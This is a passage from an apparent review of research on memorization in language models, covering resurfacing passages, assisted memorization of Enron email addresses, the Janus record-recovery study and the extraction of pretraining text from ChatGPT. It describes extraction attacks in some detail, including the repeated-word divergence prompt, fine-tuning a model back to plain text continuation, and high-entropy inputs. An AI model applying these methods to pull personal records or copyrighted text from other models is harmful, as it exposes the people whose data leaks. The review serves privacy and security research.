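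Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, offers another way to reconcile them. After one exposure, models could almost perfectly tell a passage they had seen from one they had not, while near-perfect recall usually took three exposures. Recognition also survived later training much better than recall did. A single exposure could therefore leave a passage with a lower loss without making the model able to recite it, and loss is the measure on which Duan and colleagues saw their returning passages differ from the controls. Orhan also found that models still recalled some examples almost perfectly after 100,000 updates on new data, so passages that a model has learned well can survive long training.

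Duan and colleagues treat the exceptions as memories of individual passages, but the types that Huang and colleagues found suggest that the model assembles the text from many similar examples. These explanations can overlap, because recited text is partly stored and partly predicted. When Huang and colleagues gave the opening of an inserted passage to a twin model that had never trained on it, the twin correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the model trained on the passage recited.

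A passage might also return because a model that has stored part of it can fill in more of the rest as its predictions improve. Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorize longer stretches than early ones after the same number of exposures, probably because they predict language better. But better prediction cannot fully explain Duan and colleagues' results. It would make passages appear more often than they disappear, whereas Duan and colleagues found the two equally common. Random noise also brought passages back, and noise does not make a model better at predicting text.

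There is fairly good evidence of a trace at step 10,000, since noise and loss both separated the returning passages from the controls, but without a twin model the evidence that the trace comes from a single exposure is weak.

### What happens to most passages

Later experiments with planted text mostly show decay. Wei and colleagues scored their planted passages every 2,000 steps. In all four runs where the copies appeared in only one part of training, recall of passages planted 256 times peaked once the model had seen the last copy and then declined. Bordt and Pawelczyk's gain from a single batch, mentioned earlier, peaked about 25 steps later and then faded to the level of a model that had never seen the batch. Both results are averages, so a few passages could still have persisted or returned.

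Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single exposure to a passage. They trained 32 small models from scratch, each with 124 million weights, in sets that were identical up to step 200. At that step they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch with one containing a 194-token passage, then continued training until step 9,536. Fifty steps after the exposure, the models that had seen one of the two prose passages gave its tokens a probability about 4 percent higher than matched models that had seen a different passage. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could detect no difference.

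This final result is informative for only one of the two passages, where the test would have detected an effect as large as the original one. For the other passage, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was almost twice the size of the original. The exposure also came very early, when the models had learned little.

A model that received an inserted passage ended training with weights far from those of an otherwise identical model that did not. The distance was 44 percent of that between two models trained from different random starting points, and it was nearly the same whether the inserted text was prose or random characters. A lasting difference in the weights therefore need not contain information about the passage that caused it.

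*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which urges researchers to study models throughout training, interprets the evidence much as Huang and colleagues do. It concludes that at scale most sequences leave no detectable trace and that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition. That is a fair summary of the typical case. None of these later studies repeated the weight-noise experiment, so for the exceptions, the evidence of fluctuating scores still comes from Duan and colleagues' two models, and the evidence of recovery by noise comes mainly from Pythia.

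### Recovery in a repeating order

Researchers had already seen models recover lost text without being trained on it again, under more artificial conditions. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Pythia model with 1 billion weights on 100 news articles that were not in its pretraining data. They trained on each article in turn for ten steps and went through all 100 five times in the same order.

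In the second round, the loss on the first article rose as expected while the model trained on others. It peaked around the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had undone more than half of the forgetting. The researchers call this anticipatory recovery, and measure it as

recovery = (peak loss − loss just before retraining) / (peak loss − loss just after the previous training)

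When the articles were shuffled in every round, with the first one kept in place, the loss on that first article rose until the model trained on it again. The recovery seen with a fixed order was weak in a model with 160 million weights, much stronger at 410 million, and stronger still in larger models. It also appeared, less strongly, in models that started from random weights, so it does not require pretraining.

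The model never received two articles in the same input, so it could not have learned their order as text. Yang and colleagues found that repeated training in a fixed order made neighboring articles affect the weights similarly. A step that lowered the loss on one article also lowered it on the articles before and after it. The weights moved in a loop each round, so just before an article came up again, they were close to where they had been when the model last trained on it.

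The mechanism in Yang and colleagues' experiment depends on documents repeating in a fixed order, so it can't explain latent memorization in pretraining, where the order is random and documents rarely repeat. They also measured loss, which can fall without the model reciting any text. But their experiment does show that training on one document can restore part of what a model lost about another, if the two push the weights in similar directions. The fixed order created that similarity in their experiment, but documents can also be similar because of their content.

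## Fine-tuning on related personal records

Email addresses resemble one another more than most text does because many consist of a first name, a last name and a company's domain. A training step on one address can therefore make others more probable too. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on some people's addresses makes a model output the addresses of others. They found addresses that the model did not output just after training on them but did output later, which they called assisted memorization. Unlike Duan and colleagues, who recovered latent passages by adding noise to the weights, they used only ordinary training, and they also looked for the text that caused the addresses to resurface.

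### Immediate and assisted memorization

The email addresses came from the Enron corpus, about 500,000 emails from employees of the energy company, which a US regulator made public. The researchers inserted each address exactly once into a small collection of Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, on the result. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and smaller GPT-2 models, and with congressional hearings in place of the Wikipedia articles. Before fine-tuning, they checked that the base models did not already produce any of the addresses.

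They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the training. At each one they gave the model 25,000 prompts, each a random ten-token snippet of web text, and had it continue each for 256 tokens. They then searched the output for addresses from the fine-tuning data. The prompts had nothing to do with the addresses, so this was a test of extractable memorization. They sorted the addresses into four categories:

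- **Immediate:** the address appears at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it.
- **Retained:** it appears at one checkpoint and again at the next.
- **Forgotten:** it appears at one checkpoint but not at the next.
- **Assisted:** it does not appear at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, but appears at a later one.

Immediate memorization was most common early in training. Later, assisted memorization was about three times as common as immediate memorization (mean rates of 0.03 and 0.01). It accounted for up to a third of all memorization in the experiments, though it was less prominent in the smaller GPT-2 models. Assisted addresses did not last longer than the others. In GPT-2 XL, the forgetting rate was 15.5 percent for assisted addresses and 12.1 percent for immediate ones. Some forgotten addresses returned at later checkpoints, when the newer training text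 shared short runs of tokens with them.

The categories depend on which addresses random prompts elicit. The model might have produced an address missing from 25,000 outputs if prompted with its true prefix. The "assisted" category therefore reflects when an address became easy to extract, which may be later than when the model stored it.

It is also unclear how many times the model had trained on each address. Some of the published rates cover three passes through the data, and the model trains on every address again in the second and third. Borkar and colleagues do not explain how they classify an address that first appears in the model's output after one of these repeats, so training on the same address again may have helped produce some of the addresses counted as assisted.

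### Which text brings an address back

The addresses might have become extractable later regardless of what the model trained on next. To test this, Borkar and colleagues took four assisted addresses and located the point in training at which each became extractable. They then retrained the model from the point where it had first seen each address, using fresh data from the same collection, seven times per address. The address became extractable in 10 of the 28 trials (35.7 percent). Many different batches of text could evidently bring an address back, but most did not. Four addresses are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

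Next, they listed the assisted addresses for each checkpoint. They deleted the suspected text, which was every training sequence from the preceding tenth of training that matched the names in those addresses. After they retrained the model from the previous checkpoint, only 10 of the 177 assisted addresses were still extractable.

This is good evidence that overlapping text matters, but the drop from 177 to 10 exaggerates its effect. In the replay trials, replacing the training data with other text of the same kind prevented the return about two times in three. If that rate held here, roughly 63 of the 177 addresses would still have resurfaced after an arbitrary change of data, so the fair comparison is closer to 63 against 10. Borkar and colleagues do not report a control that deleted the same amount of unrelated text, which would have measured this directly. Their filter would also have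 deleted any repeat of the address itself.

They also asked why one address returns when another with the same first name does not. They trained a simple classifier on 192 assisted addresses and 886 addresses that shared a first name with one of them but never appeared. Its features were how often the address's last name and domain occurred in the training data, and how many two-, three- and four-token runs the address shared with that data. The classifier found 87 percent of the assisted addresses, and 94 percent of those it flagged were assisted. By far the most important feature was the number of two-token runs shared with the text the model had trained on since the previous checkpoint. Overlap with older text counted slightly against an address. The 94 percent applies to a test set with one assisted address for every three others, and would be lower among all addresses, where assisted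 ones are much rarer.

Another of their experiments suggests that many addresses are close to being extractable. Borkar and colleagues extracted addresses from a fine-tuned model, deleted them from the data, and fine-tuned the base model again on the rest. The new model output addresses that the original had not. These addresses had already been more predictable to the original model than those that no model ever output. *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (Borkar, 2023) had reported the same effect in the smallest GPT-2. After Borkar removed the 44 addresses extracted from a set of 6,523, the retrained model output 20 others. These addresses were not resurfacing, because each retrained model had them in its own training data. But if many addresses are close to being extractable, a little related training could be enough for a model to output some of them.

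### The step to pretraining data

Borkar and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can make personal information from pretraining extractable. This is an extrapolation, because their models were first trained on the addresses during fine-tuning, and the addresses resurfaced within the same short run, after training on a small amount of other text. A record from pretraining may have to leave a trace that lasts through trillions of later tokens, and the interference experiments described earlier suggest that most single exposures leave no such trace.

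Borkar's 2023 study found pretraining data in the output of a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Borkar generated 2,000 samples and looked up suspicious items on the web. The samples contained a working phone number, web links, a Twitter handle and parcel tracking numbers, none of which were in the fine-tuning data.

The phone number and links are good evidence that memorized pretraining text can survive fine-tuning. Borkar does not report whether the original GPT-2 produced the same items, so they are not evidence that forgotten text returns. Some of the other matches are weak. One is the eight-digit number of an article in PubMed, a medical database with tens of millions of numbered articles, so an invented eight-digit number has a good chance of matching one.

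### The Janus study

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to bring records back on purpose, testing whether someone with a few real records from a model's training data could fine-tune the model on them to recover others. They worked mostly on GPT-2, whose developers never published its pretraining data, so they imitated pretraining in stages. They first trained GPT-2 on a collection of personal records, then on Wikipedia text until it could no longer supply the records when asked. Finally, they fine-tuned it on a few of the original pairs, such as a person's name and email address, and asked for the rest.

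The experiments used names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, people and their associated places from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and usernames and US social security numbers from Ai4Privacy. The table gives the results for the largest GPT-2 after fine-tuning on 30 pairs.

| Requested record | Records tested | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, all Enron data | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
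| Email address, non-Enron domains only | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Place, court judgments | 4,518 | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security number | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% |

Fine-tuning required very few pairs. In a somewhat smaller GPT-2, recall of the Enron addresses reached 15.5 percent after one pair, 30.6 percent after ten and 32.1 percent after thirty.

These results count as resurfacing only if the model could once recall the records. Chen and colleagues do not report how many it could recall after learning them and before the Wikipedia training. They do report that at that stage, with a few example pairs in the prompt, the model did about as well as it later did after fine-tuning. So it could probably once recall a similar share of the records, though not necessarily the same ones. After the Wikipedia training, examples in the prompt worked less well, eliciting at most 18 percent of all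 Enron addresses and 0.4 percent of those outside the company's domain.

#### What survived inside the model

Chen and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations at each stage. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar two networks' activity is in a given layer when both receive the same inputs, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). They ran the smallest GPT-2 on records not used in the final fine-tuning. After the Wikipedia training, the representations in every layer except the last were still similar to those of the model that had just learned the records. Fine-tuning on 0.1 percent of the records restored most of the last layer's similarity.

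Chen and colleagues conclude that the Wikipedia training had left most of the record-related features in place, and that a few examples were enough to reconnect them. But all the models they compared descend from the same pretrained GPT-2, which could already represent names and addresses, so similar activity could reflect that shared ability rather than a memory of particular pairs. A copy of GPT-2 that had never trained on the records would have shown how much similarity to expect without any memory of them, but the researchers do not report one. A later section covers other explanations of how a trace can survive.

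#### Real and invented pairs

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the smallest GPT-2 on real pairs it had previously learned, real pairs it had never seen, or random strings. The learned pairs restored the earlier representations best. Unseen pairs and random strings had similar effects in the first eight layers, but random strings did much worse in layers 9 to 11.

The paper reports this comparison only as similarity scores. The number of addresses each copy could recall would have been more informative. If fine-tuning on unseen pairs had worked about as well as fine-tuning on learned ones, it would mostly have been teaching the model what an Enron address looks like.

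#### GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service. After fine-tuning on ten Enron pairs, the model gave the correct address for 69.9 percent of 1,000 other people. After fine-tuning on 100 pairs, the figure was 65.8 percent. Prompts designed to get around the model's refusals yielded no correct addresses, even when they included example pairs. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 100 pairs also recovered none. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their pretraining data. Earlier research indicated that GPT-3.5 had trained on the Enron corpus, while Llama 2's developers had tried to leave out sites with a lot of personal information.

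They also fine-tuned the models on pairs that each matched a person with the place where that person lives, taken from Wikipedia text that they believed both models had trained on. Fine-tuning on ten pairs recovered 14.9 percent of the places from GPT-3.5, and fine-tuning on 100 pairs recovered 4.8 percent from Llama 2. Prompts designed to get around refusals recovered less than 1 percent from either model.

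These are the only Janus experiments on records that a model may have learned in actual pretraining, but the researchers had to infer from earlier work what the two models had trained on. They also had no measurement from a time when the models could recall the records. The results could reflect forgotten records coming back, records that chat training had suppressed, or good guesses.

### Memory or guesswork

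Anyone who knows the format of Enron email addresses (first name, dot, last name, company domain) can work out most of them from a staff list. A model that learns the format from ten examples can do the same, whether or not it trained on the addresses.

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, measured how often email addresses can be guessed from naming patterns. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose pretraining data includes the Enron corpus. They excluded addresses at Enron itself because their shared pattern would have made the test meaningless, which left 3,238 names with addresses at other domains. Given five example pairs of names and addresses from the target's domain, the largest model got 37.1 percent of the addresses right. A simple rule that applied the most common naming pattern in the examples to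 the new name got 46.9 percent right, without using any memory of the addresses.

The model did much worse when it was not told the domain. The best prompt that used only the name recovered 1.24 percent of the addresses, compared with 0.19 percent on a control set of addresses that did not occur in the training data. The difference is evidence of a small amount of memorization. The model recovered 8.8 percent when given the 200 tokens that preceded each address in the training data.

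Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the company's address pattern may inflate the Janus results on Enron addresses, so they tested the other domains separately. There, recall fell from 35.2 to 3.7 percent. That is still about 120 correct addresses, compared with six before the fine-tuning, but some of the 120 could be guesses too. In one test, they varied the share of Yahoo addresses among the fine-tuning examples. When all of the examples were Yahoo addresses, nearly 90 percent of the model's answers were as well. Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model which domains to guess. A single pair can also easily demonstrate a format, but it is hard to see how it could restore thousands of separate memories.

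The other two collections differ in how easily a model could guess the answers. Places in European court judgments are often countries, so a model that learns to answer with a common country will sometimes be right. Chen and colleagues do not report how often such an answer would be correct. Social security numbers have nine digits, and a username gives no clue to them. The increase from one correct number before fine-tuning to roughly 34 afterward is therefore the best evidence in the study that fine-tuning on some records can bring back others, although the effect is weak when guessing cannot help.

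It remains unclear how much of GPT-3.5's score on the Enron addresses came from memory. Before fine-tuning, most of the addresses it produced were not at Enron's domain, so learning the domain alone could have raised the score sharply. Llama 2 produced an address in 98 percent of cases and got every one wrong. The most likely reason is that fine-tuning never taught it the address pattern, since a model that had learned the pattern from 100 examples should have guessed at least a few addresses correctly, whether or not it had trained on the corpus. If so, Llama 2's failure doesn't rule out the domain explanation for GPT-3.5, and the comparison gives little evidence of what either model remembered.

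Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, extended the guessing objection to 32 languages. They scored each record by how much of it the prompt already contained:

cue = length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the record / length of the record

If the prompt names Tova Lind and her email address begins with "tovalind", the cue for that part of the address is 1. Luo and colleagues asked three multilingual models for the email addresses and phone numbers of people in their pretraining data. They recovered very few. The recovered email addresses had an average cue of about 0.8, compared with 0.36 for all records, and around 80 percent were Gmail addresses built from the owner's name. When they counted only records with a cue below the average, recall fell to zero in every language. Results were much the same for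 addresses that the models had never seen.

Luo and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, so their results do not directly contradict the Janus study. Their filter also undercounts memorization, because it discards any memorized address that resembles its owner's name. An address the filter discards is weak evidence of memory, but the model did not necessarily guess it.

The same objection applies to assisted memorization. Suppose a model trains on Tova Lind's email address early on and does not output it. Later it trains on the addresses of Tova Berg and Erik Lind at the same company, and then it outputs Tova Lind's. The new addresses may have strengthened a trace of the old one, or the model may have combined a first name, a last name and a domain it had just seen. In either case, removing the two later addresses would prevent the output and shared two-token sequences would predict it,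 so neither the removal experiment nor the classifier would distinguish recall from guessing.

Borkar and colleagues' check of the base models does not rule out lucky guesses either, because those models had not yet learned the format. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. It measures how often a model supplies details from medical and legal fine-tuning data, then subtracts the model's score before fine-tuning. This removes details that any model would predict, such as a common city, but not those that a model can guess once it has learned how the records look. The missing control for assisted memorization is a set of real Enron addresses left out of the fine-tuning data. The share of these addresses that the model outputs would give the rate of lucky guesses.

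### A comparison with a model that never saw the records

Li and colleagues came closest to supplying this control in *Sleeping Secrets*. In a design much like the Janus study's, they taught models 3,000 pairs of names and Enron addresses, trained them further on Wikipedia text, and tested 100 of the pairs. They also trained a copy of one model, GPT-2 medium, in the same way but without those 100 pairs. This copy had learned the format of the addresses but had never seen the ones in the test.

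One experiment fine-tuned each model on name-and-address pairs that the model had generated itself, many of them wrong, instead of real records. In the medium-sized GPT-2, recall of the test addresses rose from 42 to 63 percent. Applying the same weight changes to the copy that had not seen these addresses left its recall at 13 percent. So a model that knows the format can guess about 13 of the 100 addresses, and the 21-point gain depended on having seen them. The gain ranged from 6 to 21 points across six models, including two from the Qwen3 family.

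This comparison is the strongest evidence that related fine-tuning can revive records and not merely improve guesses, but it has a flaw. Li and colleagues computed the weight changes on the model that had seen the addresses, then transferred them to the copy, whose weights were different. The changes may simply have fit the copy less well. Fine-tuning the copy on pairs it generated itself would have been a fairer test.

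The generated pairs could also contain correct answers, since the model could still recall 42 of the addresses. Li and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with pairs generated only for names that did not occur in the data, and confirmed that the pairs contained none of the test addresses. Recall still rose from 42 to 57 percent. The increase required fine-tuning on related records, but not on the test records themselves.

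Li and colleagues also measured how the fine-tuning pairs changed the weights, using the same kind of cosine as Eichin and colleagues. A cosine near 1 means that training on the pairs also lowers the loss on the test records. The cosine was 0.81 for real pairs, 0.63 for generated pairs the researchers had selected as promising, and 0.03 for random generated pairs. The random pairs still raised recall to 53 percent, so the cosine does not fully explain the recovery.

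The results depended heavily on how predictable the addresses were. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues derived each name from its address, which made the link between them as regular as possible. They repeated the test with names from the message headers, with addresses outside Enron's domain, and with random addresses unrelated to the names. The procedure varied somewhat between tests, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

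| Link between name and address | Before | After generated pairs | After real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name derived from the address | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Name from the message header | 27% | 78% | 98% |
| Header name, non-Enron domains only | 46% | 47% | 81% |
| Random address | 1% | 1% | not reported |

Fine-tuning on generated pairs barely improved recall of addresses outside Enron's domain, while real pairs raised it by 35 points. This suggests that the addresses had left traces that fine-tuning on the model's own guesses could not recover. But the test did not include a copy of the model that had never seen the addresses, so some of the gain may come from better guesses about domains. Generated pairs also failed to restore recall after targeted unlearning, in which Li and colleagues trained a model specifically not to produce the addresses. Recall moved from 71.0 to 71.3 percent in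 one case and stayed at 32 percent in another.

The random addresses show most clearly what happens when the model cannot guess. Before the Wikipedia training, it could supply 95 percent of them, so it had certainly memorized them. Afterward it could supply 1 percent, and fine-tuning on generated pairs did not help. Real pairs might have done more, since generated ones contain no information about random strings. The closest test with real pairs is the Janus experiment on social security numbers, which recovered about 2 percent.

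## Drawing pretraining text out of chat models

In the experiments on personal records, researchers weakened a model's recall with further training and then tried to restore it. A commercial chatbot's recall of its pretraining text may never have weakened. If chat training has only suppressed a passage, anything that disrupts the chat behavior may cause the model to output it. Most of the evidence comes from ChatGPT.

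### Why ordinary prompts fail

A chat product puts the user's words inside a conversation, and the model starts its reply after a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The user therefore cannot simply have the model continue a sentence, as a base model would. Chat training also makes the model more likely to answer as an assistant than to continue the text.

Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue a passage about the BBC that ended just before the number of staff. It replied that the user had not supplied complete information about the staff. The researchers later showed that ChatGPT had memorized the passage.

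Researchers prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, with random Wikipedia snippets, as they had done with open models. Only 0.02 percent of its 50 million output tokens were part of a 50-token string that they could find in public text. The figure was at least 0.85 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a sibling model that follows instructions but is not tuned for conversation.

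By these numbers, ChatGPT seemed about 50 times more private than earlier models, though the factor depends on which model it is compared with. The smallest open model tested, OPT with 1.3 billion weights, had a rate of only 0.031 percent. Either ChatGPT had memorized very little, or chat training was keeping memorized text out of its replies.

### Divergence

The researchers found by accident that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, it did so several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text. They call this divergence. Most of the unrelated text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied from the web. With this prompt, ChatGPT emitted training data about 150 times more often than under the ordinary prompts, and three times more often than its Instruct counterpart.

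Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that $200 of queries yielded over 10,000 distinct memorized strings. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as 27,171. The longest string, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Others included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a *Nature* paper and a lot of boilerplate. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, and 16.9 percent contained some that they could also find in public text.

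The researchers also used the recovered strings to test whether chat training had hidden the text. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of the 1,000 longest strings and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5 percent exactly, and the Instruct model completed 75 percent. An auditor running this ordinary prefix test on ChatGPT would have missed more than nine in ten passages that the model had already recited.

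This is direct evidence of suppression, but it cannot show how much text chat training erased. The researchers could only test strings that ChatGPT had emitted, which excluded any text that chat training had erased.

Models fine-tuned to follow instructions can expose as much pretraining data as base models, or more, even without divergence. Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) found this in *Alpaca against Vicuna* by using one language model to write prompts for another.

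### Checking the matches

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers compared its outputs with a 9-terabyte corpus made by merging four of the largest public training collections. To make the corpus quick to search, they built an index that lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows it, much like the entries in a dictionary. They counted an output as memorized if it contained 50 consecutive tokens found in the corpus.

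Some of the recovered strings cannot be coincidences, because they contain random identifiers that no model could guess, including a bitcoin address.

The method misses memorized text more often than it wrongly flags other text, because the corpus covers only part of ChatGPT's training data. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, of which the automatic search had caught 70. Part of that gap is probably because the manual search also accepted nearly verbatim copies.

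Estimates of the total amount of recoverable text are much less certain. Over 93 percent of the recovered strings appeared only once in the output, which implies that many others had yet to appear. A statistical method that extrapolates from such counts gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token strings. The researchers thought the true number was far higher and suggested hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. This estimate assumes that the number of strings recovered from ChatGPT would grow with further queries as it did for GPT-Neo, an open model they had queried far more heavily.

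### Low yields from other models

The attack's success depended heavily on the model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35 percent of the tokens in those outputs were memorized text. Recovering this text, which came from 23 documents, cost $113. The attack did not work on GPT-4. All twelve open models that Nasr and colleagues tried also diverged but almost never recited training data. LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14 percent of cases.

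These low yields are weak evidence of how much the models have memorized. LLaMA 65B output almost 3 million distinct memorized strings when the researchers prompted it with random snippets. Gemini's 23 documents, like ChatGPT's original 0.02 percent, could mean that the model memorized less or that this method is the wrong way to extract what it memorized.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and published it 90 days later. OpenAI's model no longer responds to it in the same way. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' account for general readers, distinguishes such a patch from a fix to the underlying vulnerability. A developer can filter out repetitive requests, but the model still contains the text and can still diverge, so another prompt may succeed.

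### Fine-tuning back toward plain text

The same researchers also tried to undo the chat behavior directly. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 1,000 examples each, for $3 and $30 respectively. In every example, the user's message contained the opening words of a document and the assistant's reply was the document. The examples contained no conversation, so the models learned to continue text again.

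One set of fine-tuning examples contained ordinary documents from a public training collection, and the other contained strings that ChatGPT had emitted under divergence. After fine-tuning, the researchers prompted the models with random Wikipedia snippets and counted only memorized strings that did not occur in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to these strings.

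| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary documents | After previously extracted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

After fine-tuning on the extracted strings, almost a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses contained a memorized passage. Its rate on a separate measure was 16.87 percent, about seven times the Instruct model's 2.48 percent in the same test. Fine-tuning therefore did more than return the model to something like its earlier state. The extracted strings probably also taught it to favor text that models tend to memorize, such as notices and licenses.

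Llama 2 is the only model in the table whose base version the researchers could test, and that version emitted 4.11 percent. Fine-tuning the chat model recovered at most about a third of that rate. Nasr and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the chat model still contains more memorized text that is hard to extract. Chat training may also have erased some of it, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

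A user who fine-tunes a model in this way can also ask for a particular text. One test prompted the fine-tuned model with the openings of strings that ChatGPT had emitted earlier and that were not in the fine-tuning data. The model returned the next 50 tokens exactly in over 75 percent of cases. For excerpts from published books and for a set of toxic web texts, it returned at least 50 tokens in about 4 percent of cases. The 4 percent figure is a minimum, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these texts were in the training data. A fine-tuned GPT-4 also reproduced portions of several *New York Times* articles.

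The objection that the Enron results could come from guessing is weak here, because fine-tuning cannot teach a model the next 50 tokens of a book that is not in the fine-tuning data.

### Proposed causes of divergence

#### A return to the pretraining objective

Nasr and colleagues suggested in 2023 that divergence makes the model revert from its chat training to predicting ordinary text, which it learned first. The fine-tuning results show that memorized text comes out once a model goes back to continuing text, but not that a repetitive task makes it go back.

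In the repetition task, the researchers found that only single-token words caused divergence. In the Instruct model, whose probabilities they could see, the probability of repeating such a word again fell from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent after a few hundred repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 percent even after several thousand repetitions.

They conjecture that a long run of one word might act like the special token developers put at each boundary between documents when packing them into training sequences. A model learns to disregard everything before that token and start afresh. In LLaMA 7B, the internal signals for the repeated word came to resemble those for the token that opens a sequence. But this is a correlation, and LLaMA 7B diverges without reciting training data.

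They also suggested that ChatGPT had so much text to leak because OpenAI may have trained it on the same data many times, to improve it without making it larger and more expensive to run. In a set of models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of passes over their data, more passes made more text extractable.

#### Attention sinks

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced divergence to particular parts of the network. Each layer processes a token by mixing in information from that token and earlier ones, in proportions called attention weights, which sum to 1. In many models the first token receives far more attention than its content warrants. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and it seems to help models write fluently.

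In Llama 2 the sink forms in two steps. Units in the first attention layer mostly attend to tokens other than the one they are processing. The first token has no others before it, so it can attend only to itself, which marks it as the first. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this mark by adding very large values to the token's internal representation, which makes later layers attend to it.

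A long run of one word confuses the first step. Suppose k tokens of other text precede n copies of a word, and no token in the other text can receive more than c times the attention that any copy receives. Then

share of attention on the other text ≤ (k × c) / (k × c + n)

With invented values of 10 for k and 20 for c, the limit is 80 percent after 50 copies and about 4 percent after 5,000. In the first layer all the copies carry the same information, so as n grows the mixture approaches what the layer would compute for the word alone. A word alone is a first token, so the layer marks the copies as first tokens too, the neurons fire for them, and the copies become attention sinks.

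Yona and colleagues supported this account with interventions. When they set the output of the responsible neurons to zero, the large values shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones. They then built a patch that holds the neuron at its normal low level for every token after the first. In the examples they print, the patched model kept repeating the word where the original had switched to other text. The patch changed scores on five standard tests by less than two points in each of three models.

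The researchers also predicted from this account that different tokens handled by the same part of the first layer would create sinks without exact repetition, and they found this in Llama 2. A filter that only looks for repeated words would miss such inputs. The researchers did not measure how often these inputs cause divergence or leakage.

This explains why a model stops repeating, but Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear how attention sinks lead to leaked training data. Their example of leakage, from a Pythia model, is a passage on 3D printing that rephrases a web page in the training data, so it would not meet the 50-token standard. The details also vary between models, and some words do not create sinks even in Llama 2. Yona and colleagues could not examine ChatGPT's internals.

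#### Uncertainty

A diverging model may recite training data, produce something meaningless, or do one after the other. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal that distinguishes these cases. They used entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(u) × log₂ p(u)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. H is zero when the model gives one token a probability of 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, H reaches almost 15 bits when all tokens are equally likely.

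Ko and colleagues gave the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model 500 repetitive prompts, and it diverged on 78 percent of them. Just before it recited memorized text, such as "The Lord is my shepherd", entropy rose sharply and then stayed high for several tokens. Entropy sometimes rose in other outputs too, but usually less and more briefly. They describe the spike as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of leakage. It can be necessary only when the prompt doesn't contain the passage's opening, because a model given that opening can recite a well-memorized text with very low entropy at every token.

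After observing the spike in entropy, the researchers searched for inputs that keep entropy high throughout. On base models, these inputs gave extraction rates of up to 22.2 percent for Llama 2 70B and 16.0 percent for Llama 1 65B, with no knowledge of the training data. Because the researchers manipulated uncertainty, the results support a causal link between uncertainty and extraction. However, the inputs are strings of unrelated tokens that also differ from normal prompts in other ways, so uncertainty may not be the only cause.

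For chat models, the researchers added fine-tuning on questions paired with the answers to other questions. Extraction rates reached 18.8 percent for Llama 3 Instruct 70B and 10.6 percent for Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B, compared with 2.8 and 1.0 percent for Nasr and colleagues' fine-tuning method without access to training data. The researchers meant the mismatched answers to weaken the chat behavior and confuse the model. They also dropped the conversation format from the prompts, so the gain could come from any of these changes.

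The attention-sink and uncertainty accounts are compatible. If a run of repeated words makes a model behave as though a new document were starting, the model has almost no useful context for predicting the next token, so its predictions should have high entropy. It may then produce the document openings it has memorized best. No intervention has yet tested this whole sequence.

### Books in three versions of Llama

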